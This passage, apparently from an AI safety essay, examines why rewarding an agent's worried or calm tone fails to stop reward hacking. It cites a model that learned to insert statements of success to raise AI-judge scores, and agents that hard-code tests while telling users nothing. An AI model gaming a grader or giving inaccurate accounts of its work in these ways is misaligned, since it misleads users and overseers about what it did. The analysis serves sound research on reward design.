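Using the trick scores 0.4 points higher whether the agent sounds worried or calm. Training would teach the agent to keep using the trick and to sound worried about everything. If sounding calm earned a bonus instead, the agent would learn to sound calm about everything and would still use the trick.

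The developer could reward a worried tone only when the agent has taken a shortcut, but the grader would then have to detect the shortcut. If it can do that, it can penalise the shortcut or reward the agent for describing it. Rewarding the tone would waste that information, since the agent could earn the reward without telling the user what it had done.

Models can also learn to write reassuring text because graders reward it. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict the output of software tools learned to insert statements of success. These raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate. A model's account of its own state can change even without further training. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that wording that suggested relief led four models to describe an unchanged task as less unpleasant.

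Training a model's tone can also change its behaviour in unintended ways. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), such training shifted models' stated confidence by up to about 2.5 points on a scale from 1 to 9 and changed how often they gave up on hard problems. A reward for sounding worried could therefore make an agent less confident and quicker to give up, without making it less likely to hard-code a test.
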